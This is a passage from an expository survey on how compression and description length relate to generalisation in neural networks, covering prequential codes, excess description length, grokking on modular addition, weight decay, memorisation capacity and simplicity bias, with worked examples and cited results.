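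Yet Chinchilla predicts new Wikipedia text better than the small transformer does, so counting model size this way ranks the two wrongly. Two bytes per weight is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description, and probably a very loose one. Standard file compressors don't lower it much. On a transformer with 38 million weights, gzip reduced the weights only to 92.2% of their original size. A prequential code avoids the problem because the weights are never sent. Delétang and colleagues point out that the size of the training script would be counted instead, but they didn't use this code because both the sender and the receiver would have to train the network.

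### Paying for the model while learning

In a prequential code, the sender and the receiver agree beforehand on the network, its starting weights and every detail of the training procedure, down to the random seed. Both also have the inputs, which for the addition table are the pairs of numbers. The sender encodes the first answer with the untrained network. The receiver decodes it, and both then train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. They use the updated network for the second answer, and so on. The total length is

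$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)},$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the model trained on the first $i-1$ items. At the end the receiver has all the answers and the trained network too.

Training a network in a single pass over fresh data gives the prequential code length of that data without a separate measurement. The training program computes the loss on each new batch before using that batch to change the weights. As Donoway and colleagues explain, the sum of these losses is the prequential code length. It equals the area under the training loss curve.

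This sum distinguishes the two solutions to the addition table. Stored entries don't help a memoriser predict new ones, so its total is the full 26,128 bits. A learner that finds the rule after 500 entries has a total of 500 × 6.82, or about 3,410 bits, and adds almost nothing afterwards. If it needs 1,000 entries, the total is about 6,820 bits. Each extra entry it needs adds another 6.82 bits, so the sum rewards finding the rule early.

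The reward is indirect, though, because gradient descent changes the weights to lower the loss on the current batch, not to make the network learn faster from later batches. The summed loss measures how well a training procedure learns, but the procedure doesn't minimise it. Still, in a single pass, stored answers lower the loss only if the same entries come up again.

When training makes repeated passes over the data, the training loss no longer gives a code length, because a memoriser can bring its loss to zero from the second pass on. Some networks need many passes. The one that learned the addition table in the experiment by Nanda and colleagues needed about 10,000. A prequential code can still be used with such networks if the sender and receiver both train to completion on the items sent so far, for as many passes as they like, before encoding the next block. Blier and Ollivier (2018)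 used a code of this kind in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, retraining only at certain points to save computation. They encoded the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed length. A variational code, which sends the weights only as precisely as the predictions require, took six times as many bits. The network classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. A network with far more weights than examples can therefore still compress its data, provided the weights don't have to be sent.

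Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, note that a full description of the data must include the learning algorithm as well as the prequential code. A learner whose starting weights already contained all 12,769 answers would need almost no bits to encode the sample. As with the Occam bound, the code length is informative only if nobody has fitted the learner to the data in advance.

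### Regret and excess description length

How much of a prequential code paid for learning, and how much for data that the model still can't predict? The answer depends on which data the final model has to encode. Regret is the prequential code length minus the code length of the training data under the final model. Excess description length (EDL), which Donoway and colleagues introduced, instead subtracts the code length of equally many fresh items under the final model. If $\ell_{\text{train}}$ and $\ell_{\text{fresh}}$ are the final model's average losses in bits,

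$$\text{regret} = L_{\text{preq}} - n\,\ell_{\text{train}}, \qquad \text{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n\,\ell_{\text{fresh}}.$$

Regret therefore exceeds EDL by $n(\ell_{\text{fresh}} - \ell_{\text{train}})$, which is the generalisation gap times the number of examples. The table below assumes that the fresh entries are all unseen and that the memoriser spreads its probability evenly over their possible answers.

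| | Memoriser | Learner that finds the rule after 500 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential code length | 26,128 | about 3,410 |
| Training entries under the final model | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh entries under the final model | 26,128 | 0 |
| Regret | 26,128 | about 3,410 |
| EDL | about 0 | about 3,410 |

Regret measures all the information that both learners have absorbed about their training data, while EDL measures only the part that also helps them predict new entries. None of the 26,128 bits the memoriser has absorbed help it predict new entries.

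A large EDL doesn't mean the final model is good. A learner that needs 3,000 entries to find the rule has an EDL of about 20,460 bits and ends up with the same rule. One that could add before training started has an EDL of zero, like the memoriser. Donoway and colleagues use this to study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task. A small EDL together with a large improvement suggests that the model already had the skill and the examples only brought it out, whereas a large EDL suggests that the model had to learn something new.

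EDL can also be negative. Suppose the memoriser keeps training after its first pass until it puts so much probability on wrong guesses that its loss on each fresh entry is 19.9 bits. Its EDL is then about −50,000 bits, while its regret is still 26,128 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average if no training step raises the expected loss on fresh data. Training far beyond the point where that loss is lowest breaks this condition.

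### Is regret the size of the model?

A prequential code gives the receiver both the data and the network, but all of its bits encode labels and none are set aside for the weights. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) nevertheless uses the code's regret to estimate the description length of the final model, computing it as the area under the loss curve that lies above its final level. Treating regret as a measure of the network's length is easy to justify for a two-part code, because, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out, the regret of such a code is at least the length of its model part.

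Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a similar result for the prequential case. They keep the inputs fixed, let the labels vary as they would in repeated samples, and ask how often training arrives at each setting of the weights. If training has no randomness of its own, weights that it reaches with probability $q$ get a code of $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. The expected regret is then at least the expected length of this code. (For training with random elements, they subtract the bits that describe only the random choices.)

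The theorem assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as would an observer who knew the inputs, the final weights and how training works. A network that underfits violates this assumption, and so can one that memorises so thoroughly that the labels can be read off its weights. Yang and colleagues can't check the assumption directly for real networks, so they test whether regret correlates with the generalisation gap instead.

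The code in this theorem is also very different from the shortest program. If the 3,831 answers are random, each set of answers leads the memoriser to different weights. Describing these weights takes 26,128 bits, which equals the memoriser's regret. But in the real addition table the pairs determine the answers, so training without randomness always produces the same weights. The code then needs zero bits to describe the weights, whether they hold the rule or the stored answers. The bound is true in this case but trivial, and it doesn't show that a learner with low regret has found a short rule.

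### Random labels and decisive examples

In one of the small worked cases that Donoway and colleagues use to explain EDL, each label is drawn at random from $k$ equally likely values, independently of the input. No model can encode fresh labels in fewer than $\log_2 k$ bits each on average. If the learner guesses evenly throughout, its prequential code takes $n \log_2 k$ bits, $n$ fresh labels take the same number, and the EDL is zero. They state that EDL is zero for random labels in general, even when a network memorises them. That seems too strong, because a network that memorises random labels may become overconfident on fresh inputs, which makes its EDL negative. A safer conclusion is that a clearly positive EDL indicates that the labels contained something to learn.

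A single example can also determine which of many hypotheses is true. Suppose a model has learned that each answer in a table is $(a + b + c) \bmod 113$, but not which of 113 equally likely values the constant $c$ takes. Encoding the first entry takes 6.82 bits and determines $c$. The EDL is only 6.82 bits, but the loss on every later entry falls from 6.82 bits to zero. A few examples can therefore greatly improve a model that has already learned most of what it needs.

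Donoway and colleagues go further and say that a yes-or-no label can provide many bits of information about the underlying rule. This happens only when the label is surprising. If just one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses predicts "yes", then seeing "yes" removes 10 bits of uncertainty. The learner had given "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so encoding it also takes 10 bits. Averaged over both possible labels, a yes-or-no answer can't provide more than one bit about the hypotheses. The length of the prequential code includes all the information the learner gains from the labels.

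### Training on many small datasets

Elmoznino and colleagues describe a setting in which training does minimise a prequential code length. They study in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. The input is a small dataset of questions and answers, and the model predicts each answer from the examples before it. The learning algorithm is the network's computation on this input, so the sum of the prediction losses is the prequential code length of the dataset. Gradient descent lowers this sum over many datasets, and so it adjusts the learning algorithm itself.

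Suppose each dataset is a sample from a table with its own hidden constant $c$. A network that only looks up earlier entries has a loss of 6.82 bits on every new entry, while one that infers $c$ from the first entry has that loss only once per dataset. The usual next-token loss is therefore much lower for the second network, although it includes no explicit penalty for complexity. A network can still store information in its weights without penalty, but with enough different datasets it can't do well by storing them all.

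To test this account, Elmoznino and colleagues compared a model trained to predict new answers with a control model trained to predict answers already in its input. The control objective rewards fitting the given examples, as an ordinary training loss does. To stop the control model from copying the answer, they made it compress its examples into a short list of numbers before it received the question, and they built the other model the same way to keep the comparison fair. The tasks were fitting noisy linear functions, fitting sums of sine waves, and Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden code from feedback on guesses. The model trained on new answers had lower error on all three tasks when there were few examples, by a larger margin on the harder tasks, but the two models did equally well when there were many. Given 15 points from a noisy line or cubic curve, the control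 model fitted the noise by using higher powers than it needed.

They also compared in-context learning with a small network trained from scratch on each dataset by gradient descent. The in-context learner did better when data were scarce. On Mastermind, gradient descent overtook it with more data because the in-context learner underfitted, failing to use all the information in its examples. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that one pass through a transformer has too little computation and room for a complicated model of the task, whereas gradient descent can run for as long as necessary. Of the architectures they tried on Mastermind, only a transformer without the squeezing step did well.

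Success on the training tasks doesn't guarantee a short code on a new kind of task either, because training shortens the code only for the sort of datasets it includes. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did worse on Mastermind than a baseline that predicted answers only from how often each had occurred so far. That result is too old to be strong evidence about current models, but the general limitation still applies to them.

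### Putting the model's length into the objective

A more direct remedy is to restore the missing term $L(h)$ and train on the whole two-part code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) examines how to do this for transformers. The difficulty is choosing the code for the weights, because if that code can't express some regularity briefly, training doesn't reward the network for finding it.

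Their ideal is a code that describes any computable function in as many bits as its Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant. No other two-part code can be shorter by more than a constant, whatever the data. A single transformer can't reach this ideal, because it has a limited number of layers and limited room for its input. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of ever larger transformers, and prove that there are codes for such a family whose shortest total length approaches the ideal, again up to a constant. They do this by building a transformer that simulates a general-purpose computer and reads its program from a series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. Encoding the weights then takes as many bits as the program has.

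A code built around one simulated computer would be awkward to train with, so they also prove the result for a version that gradient descent can optimise. In this version, weights that cluster around a few shared values get a shorter code, and weights that don't affect the output add nothing to its length. The constant in the guarantees doesn't depend on the data, but it may be large compared with any real dataset. The guarantees also apply only to the best possible weights and don't ensure that training will find them.

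Shaw and colleagues tested this last point on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. They trained transformers on short strings and tested them on longer ones. In one run they started from weights they had constructed by hand to solve the task. All the networks in the table got every training string right.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
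|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cross-entropy only | not counted | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Under the new objective, the hand-built solution is over 3,000 times shorter than the one training found from a random start. The objective clearly favours the solution that generalises, but the optimiser didn't reach it. A smaller network on an even simpler task failed in a similar way, with its weights gathering around one value instead of several. These are two toy tasks, and a better optimiser might succeed, but they show that adding the model's length to the loss isn't enough by itself to make training find the solution that generalises.

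### Equal test loss, different behaviour

All the codes so far weight each situation by how often it occurs. In another of Donoway and colleagues' worked cases, a rule that saves one bit on 1% of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits. If the inputs never occur in the training or test distribution, learning how to handle them saves no bits.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that this matters for language models even when their test loss is as low as possible. They trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as "aabb". These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in this language, and how the model continues it doesn't affect the cross-entropy.

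Averaged over 20 training runs, the transformer nevertheless continued 43.7% of such prompts so that the numbers matched. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with extra examples of broken prompts, one with helpful continuations and one with harmful ones. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the original model but differed widely in how often they kept the numbers equal. Since the loss can't account for the 43.7%, Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to the inductive bias of the transformer and its training, meaning whatever makes training favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

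Reizinger and colleagues show that a weaker form of this problem can persist even when a model gives nearly every string some probability, as real language models do. They use a source of text for which earlier work had proved that a perfect model learns from examples in its prompt. They then construct a model whose cross-entropy is higher than the perfect model's by an arbitrarily small amount, but which gives the wrong answer after a long prompt of examples. Such prompts are so rare in the source that the mistakes hardly affect the average. The proof shows only that this model exists, and ordinary training may never produce it.

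Two networks that compute the same function can differ in what they learn next. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing its predictions. The two models had the same loss before fine-tuning, but their accuracy afterwards differed by 10%.

Penalising the length of the model's description doesn't always determine how the model behaves outside the distribution. On the addition table, a program can divide the sum by 113 and keep the remainder, or it can subtract 113 once whenever the sum is 113 or more. Both methods give the right answer for all 12,769 entries, because no sum in the table exceeds 224. But for 200 + 100, the remainder is 74, while a single subtraction gives 187. Both programs are short, and which one is shorter depends on the programming language.

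## What tips training towards the compressed solution

Large neural networks can store all their training labels, yet they often generalise well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made this a standard puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training the same networks on correct labels and on random ones. One of their datasets was CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. For the random version, they replaced every label with a randomly chosen class and kept the training settings the same.

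| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. None of these runs used weight decay or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

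Random labels for CIFAR10's 50,000 training images take 50,000 × log₂ 10 = 166,096 bits to write down, and almost certainly have no shorter description. The Inception network could memorise them by storing only a tenth of a bit per weight. When trained on the true labels, it had as much room to memorise them, but it scored 85.8% on new images, where memorised labels alone would have scored 10%.

These networks can fit more than simple patterns, so limited capacity doesn't explain why they generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a network limited to simple patterns would have had a high training error on random labels, and these networks had almost none. Explicit regularisation doesn't explain their generalisation either, since weight decay and data augmentation together raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.8% to 89.1%.

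The regularity in the data matters, since random labels contain no rule to find. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had learned the remaining regularity and memorised the rest, like learning the rule for addition and memorising misprints as exceptions. But a network can memorise answers even when the data contain a rule, and several other influences affect which solution training reaches.

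### More data than the network can store

A network can't memorise more than its weights can hold. To find this limit, Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random sequences, which a model can learn only by storing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads) drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. They measured how much a trained model had stored by how many fewer bits its training sequences took to encode with the model's predictions than without them.

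The amount stored grew with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for storage. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

They then trained models on deduplicated web text. As the dataset's size approached a model's capacity, the model's loss on new text rose. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, the loss on new text fell quickly, and the model held less information about individual training sequences. Researchers call this rise and second fall in test loss double descent.

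Morris and colleagues suggest that a model which can no longer store examples individually has to share information between them, and that this sharing leads to generalisation. They offer this only as a theory. A larger dataset also contains more evidence about the language, which should lower test loss whether or not the model is full. But the extra evidence alone wouldn't explain why the improvement starts when capacity runs out.

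Large language models are far beyond that point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth the size of its training text.

The network that learned the addition table had no such shortage of capacity. Its dimensions imply about 227,000 weights, which could store 816,000 bits at the same rate, while the 3,831 answers in its sample take 26,128 bits. The image networks also had spare capacity. A shortage of capacity may make a network more likely to learn a rule, but networks also learn rules when they have enough capacity to memorise the answers.

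### Why repeated passes favour storage

In a single pass over fresh examples, a stored answer is rarely used again, and updates for other examples may overwrite it. With repeated passes over the same sample, a stored answer lowers the loss on its entry in every pass, as the rule does. Nanda and colleagues used all 3,831 entries for every update, so each update adjusted the network to fit those particular entries.

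The random-label experiments show the same effect. Zhang and colleagues explain that their networks could fit the random labels because the labels stayed the same on every pass through the training set, and that they started to do so only after several passes. Morris and colleagues trained every model for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so larger datasets got fewer passes. One model stored about 3.6 million bits from most of its datasets but only 1.98 million from the largest, whose 8 million sequences it saw about 256 times each. Morris and colleagues expect that more passes would have brought it closer to capacity.

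When an example is duplicated in the training data, the model makes extra passes over it. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that language models reproduce more of their training text the more often it occurs in the data. Larger models also reproduced more, as did models given longer prompts.

Repeating training examples makes memorising them worthwhile, but it doesn't rule out a compressed solution. The addition network still learned the rule, long after it had fitted its training examples.

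### How a network learned to add

Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Power and colleagues first reported it, on small arithmetic tasks. (Morris and colleagues also use the word for the improvement that comes when a dataset exceeds a model's capacity, but that change depends on dataset size, not training time.) Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network does addition, which let them see what was happening during the delay.

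The network places the numbers on a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours, so 60 is 60/113 of a turn and 70 is 70/113 of a turn. Together they make 130/113 of a turn, which is one full turn plus 17/113. A full turn leads back to the start, so this gives the correct answer, 17, without a separate step to divide by 113 and keep the remainder.

The network then has to read off the answer. It gives each candidate answer $c$ a score that is highest when $c$ matches the position of the hand. A single clock would hardly separate neighbouring numbers: if 17 scores 1, then 16 and 18 both score 0.998. The network therefore uses several clocks, on which neighbouring numbers are $k/113$ of a turn apart, and adds up the scores:

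$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}.$$

If the five clocks are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because two numbers that are close together on one clock are usually far apart on another.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies $k$ raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

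Removing the five frequencies at earlier stages of training also shows how much the network depended on them at each stage. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training data and didn't use the clocks. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the training and test losses barely changed, but the answers on the training data came to depend increasingly on the clocks, and the sum of the squared weights fell. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, that sum fell much faster, the remains of the stored answers disappeared, and the test loss dropped.

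The sudden improvement on unseen entries therefore came at the end of a gradual change. The network had built the clocks well before the test loss fell, but the stored answers probably still interfered on unseen entries. Weight decay seems to have driven the network both to build the clocks and to remove the stored answers. With less weight decay the change took longer, and without any regularisation these networks didn't grok.

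### The cost of memorising under weight decay

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why weight decay should have this effect. A network computes a score for each possible answer, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Once the right answer has the highest logit, the network can still lower its cross-entropy by increasing the gap between that logit and the others, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so training settles where larger weights would raise the penalty by as much as they lower the cross-entropy.

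Suppose that stored answers need squared weights totalling 100 to reach a certain confidence on the training data, and that the clocks need 40. (The numbers are invented.) Both give the same cross-entropy on the training data, but replacing the stored answers with the clocks lowers the penalty by 60. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the total loss after the network has memorised the training data. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism inside a network a "circuit", and call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with smaller weights.

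The delay in grokking also requires the network to memorise faster than it learns the rule. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation in which gradient descent adjusts the strengths of two ready-made lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. When the table that was correct everywhere was more efficient but slower to learn, grokking occurred. When it was less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables were learned equally fast, there was no delay. Varma and colleagues leave open why real networks learn the rule more slowly.

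On a large enough training set, a circuit that follows the rule should need smaller weights than one that memorises. Each new training entry gives the memorising circuit another answer to store, while the circuit that follows the rule already gets the new entry right. The weights needed to memorise should therefore grow with the training set, while those needed for the rule should not. The two circuits should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, below which weight decay favours memorising.

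Storing answers at 6.82 bits each takes more bits than a 500-bit rule once there are 74 entries. Varma and colleagues place the crossover much later in real one-layer transformers, at somewhat below 1,500 entries of the addition table. The size of the weights evidently isn't a direct measure of description length, although both grow with the number of stored answers.

They tested the theory in several ways. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, and to isolate the rule, they trained networks on large samples and kept those that relied almost entirely on the clocks. At equal logits, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the sample grew, while the weights of the others didn't depend on sample size. (Both kinds varied a good deal between runs.)

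The theory also predicts that a network can lose the rule after learning it. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they could add, then continued training on a small part of it. If that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the other entries fell almost to zero, which they call ungrokking. The strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on this threshold, as the theory predicts, because stronger decay penalises both circuits more without changing which is penalised less. They found the same pattern on several other tasks.

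Ungrokking is good evidence for the theory because the remaining entries all agreed with the rule and the networks received no new examples that might have displaced it. It also shows that weight decay pushes networks towards whichever solution needs smaller weights, which for a small enough sample is storing the answers.

Near the critical size, a network may end up with a mix of both circuits. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs on samples of 1,500 to 2,050 entries. At least six runs ended with intermediate accuracy on unseen entries, such as 83%. This outcome is consistent with the theory but doesn't strictly follow from it, so it supports the theory less than ungrokking does.

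The theory is incomplete, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. Grokking is slower and often harder to produce this way, and Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay, but weaker. They also warn that arithmetic tasks are unusual in having one memorising and one general kind of solution with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and learns them at different speeds. Its overall performance may improve gradually even if some of these circuits replace stored examples as the general solution does in arithmetic tasks.

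Grokking also occurs outside this setting. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have seen it in networks other than transformers, although only in a limited number of classification tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, reports that grokking isn't confined to algorithmic tasks and that changing the size of the initial weights can produce or prevent it. Varma and colleagues suggest that initial size matters because a network with very large initial weights memorises quickly, but weight decay takes a long time to shrink those weights.

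### Does the network become simpler?

If grokking is compression, the shortest description of the network should get shorter as the network generalises. The size of a compressed file of the weights gives an upper bound on the length of that description. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) first compressed the weights directly. The file size hardly changed during training, because random detail from the initial weights and the training process made up most of the file.

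They therefore removed as much detail as they could before compressing. They rounded the weights and, where this saved space, replaced tables of weights with simpler ones built from a few repeated patterns. They searched for the version that compressed to the smallest file while changing the training loss by less than a fixed tolerance. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by direct compression.

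DeMoss and colleagues applied this to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Complexity rose as the networks memorised, with or without regularisation. It then fell in the regularised networks as they generalised, but stayed high in the unregularised networks, which never generalised. The rise and fall appeared at several settings of the tolerance.

The unregularised control shows that longer training alone doesn't lower complexity. But it doesn't establish that the fall in complexity caused the networks to generalise, since regularisation may have caused both. Besides weight decay, the main experiment added noise to the networks' weights and penalised the number of independent patterns in them. These directly push down what the complexity measure counts, so some fall isn't surprising. The timing is more informative, because complexity first rose under the same regularisation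 and fell only when the networks generalised.

The result also depends on the compression method. With rounding alone, the measure did not show the rise and fall in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction. Even with the best compression, the files were too large for an Occam bound to give a useful guarantee.

In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) measure the complexity of the function a network computes instead of the length of its weights. They take two inputs, move from one to the other in a straight line, and check whether the network's output also moves in a straight line. If it does, one linear formula covers both inputs. Comparing all pairs gives an effective number of different linear formulas, which they call the linear mapping number. If the inputs fall into three groups of equal size with one formula each, the number is 3.

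Liu and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 31, on combining rearrangements of four objects, and on comparing five-digit strings of zeros and ones digit by digit. On all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell as the networks went from memorising to generalising, and it tracked the test loss more closely than the size of the weights did. On the string task, it rose again for a while after the network had generalised, moving between about 15 and 20. They suspect that the network was switching between treating three and four cases for each of the five digits. Both solutions generalise, so the network became more complex but still generalised.

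All their networks used weight decay, and they report no unregularised control. The measure also worked well at only one layer. Still, two different measures of complexity fell as networks generalised, so the result is less likely to be an artefact of either one.

It is less clear whether language models go through such phases. In a 2025 workshop paper, Yu claims that language-model training alternates between memorising and compressing. The claim is about the information in the model's internal representations, which can shrink even if the description of the weights does not get shorter. This single result justifies looking for such cycles in larger models, but it is not enough to conclude that language models generalise through them.

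### A bias towards simple functions before training

Liu and colleagues also noticed that their networks were close to linear before training. Other research has found that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. If most weight settings that fit the data also follow a simple rule, training may find that rule without any penalty on complexity.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Such a network has $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, even one repeat would be extremely improbable. Some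 functions appeared many times, and all the frequent ones were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could describe their 128 outputs briefly. In a similar test with a larger network and 1,000 images from CIFAR10, frequent labellings also tended to have low complexity.

Roughly speaking, a simple function constrains a network's weights less than a complex one does. A network that always answers "no" needs only a strongly negative final score, so most of its weights can take almost any value. A network that gives 128 unrelated answers must have many of its weights in the right relation to each other. The theory behind the experiment gives an upper bound on the share of weight settings that compute a function, and this bound shrinks exponentially as the function's description length grows.

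For the addition table, suppose that a function of $K$ bits takes up a share of the weight settings proportional to $2^{-K}$. The rule needs 500 bits, so its share is proportional to $2^{-500}$. A function that gives the right answers on the sample but arbitrary ones elsewhere needs 87,087 bits for the whole table, so its share is proportional to $2^{-87{,}087}$. The 8,938 unseen entries can be filled in $2^{60{,}959}$ ways, so the combined share of all such functions is proportional to $2^{60{,}959 - 87{,}087} = 2^{-26{,}128}$. Nearly every setting of the weights that fits the sample would therefore compute the rule.

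The outcome depends on the strength of the bias. If each additional bit reduced a function's share of the space by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2, the functions with arbitrary answers would together take up more space than the rule.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found such an effect in real networks. They used the same 128 inputs and a kind of network whose bias towards simple functions weakens when the initial weights are larger. They trained networks with small and large initial weights on half of the inputs until the networks made no training errors, then tested them on the other half. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias generalised much worse. Their bias still made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but that wasn't enough to outweigh the number of complex functions.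 On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly.

### Volume or optimiser?

Researchers disagree about whether networks generalise because simple functions take up more of the space of weights or because gradient descent leads to good solutions within it. Valle Pérez and colleagues favour the first explanation. They point out that networks also generalise when trained with very different optimisers, including some that don't use gradients. Replacing stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data for each update, with ordinary gradient descent changes test performance by at most a few percentage points. Their guarantees assume that training is almost equally likely to reach any setting of the weights that makes no training errors.

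Zhang and colleagues consider the role of the optimiser instead, using linear models as an example. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, with both inputs equal to 1 and the answer 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly. Gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount on this example, so from (0, 0) it arrives at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest weights. From (5, −5) it arrives at (6, −4). When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 6. The result depends on both the optimiser and where it starts.

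Small weights don't explain generalisation by themselves, even in linear models. On handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found the smallest weights that fitted the training labels perfectly, and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6%, although the norm of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

Mingard and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the volume explanation. They calculated which functions a network should end up with if its weights were picked at random from the settings that fit the data. The calculation matched the main trends in what gradient descent found, for networks with the stronger and the weaker bias. They also cite a comparison on many datasets and architectures in which random picking and gradient descent approximately agreed. However, larger initial weights change the starting point of training as well as the bias, and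 the linear example shows that the starting point can affect the final solution.

Grokking is hard to explain by volume alone. If the rule takes up nearly all of the space of solutions and training picks evenly from that space, a network should find the rule as soon as it fits the sample. On the addition table, networks memorise the answers first, and in the experiments of Nanda and DeMoss they kept the memorised answers unless regularisation removed them. Either the clocks take up far less of the space than expected for a 500-bit program, or training doesn't pick evenly. The agreement that Mingard and colleagues found may hold for many ordinary tasks but not for this one.

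Without weight decay, the image networks lost a few points of accuracy at most, while the addition networks failed completely. This may be because similar images usually have the same label, so a smooth function that fits the training images already gets many new ones right. Smoothness doesn't help on the addition table, where the network has to build the clocks before it can get new sums right. Generalisation probably depends largely on the network's initial bias for images and on regularisation for addition.

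| Condition | Favours a compressed solution | Favours a memorised solution | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity in the data | Labels follow a rule | Labels are random | Zhang and colleagues |
| Amount of data relative to capacity | More than the network can store | The network can store it all | Morris and colleagues, though other networks generalised with room to spare |
| Repetition | Fresh examples | Many passes or duplicates | Morris and colleagues; Carlini and colleagues |
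| Sample size under weight decay | Above the critical size | Below the critical size | Varma and colleagues, on arithmetic tasks |
| Regularisation on arithmetic tasks | Present, with enough data | Absent | Nanda and colleagues; DeMoss and colleagues; others saw slower grokking without weight decay |
| Initial bias | Strong bias towards simple functions | Weaker bias, from large initial weights | Valle Pérez and colleagues; Mingard and colleagues |

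## How well measured compression accounts for generalisation in real networks

Evidence that compression explains generalisation in real networks can be a bound, a correlation or a causal test. A bound is a ceiling on one network's error, calculated from the network's compressed size. Researchers call a bound non-vacuous if it is below the error of random guessing, which is 99.1% on the addition table. A non-vacuous bound proves that the network has learned something that holds for new data, but the bound may be far above the real error. For example, the 500-bit rule for addition has a bound of 9.2% and an error of zero.

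A correlation shows that, in some collection of networks, those that compress better also generalise better. A third factor, such as weight decay, may cause both. Testing for causation requires changing how compressed a network's solution is, keeping other things fixed, and checking whether the error on fresh data changes. This is difficult because almost anything that compresses a network also affects how it trains.

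### Turning compressed weights into a bound

To compute an Occam bound, researchers compress a network with a code fixed in advance. The description length is the size of the compressed file plus a few bits that mark where it ends. The bound's penalty grows with the square root of the number of bits per training example. For a loss such as cross-entropy, researchers multiply this penalty by the range of the loss on a single example. The remaining task is to find a small file that encodes a network that still fits the training data.

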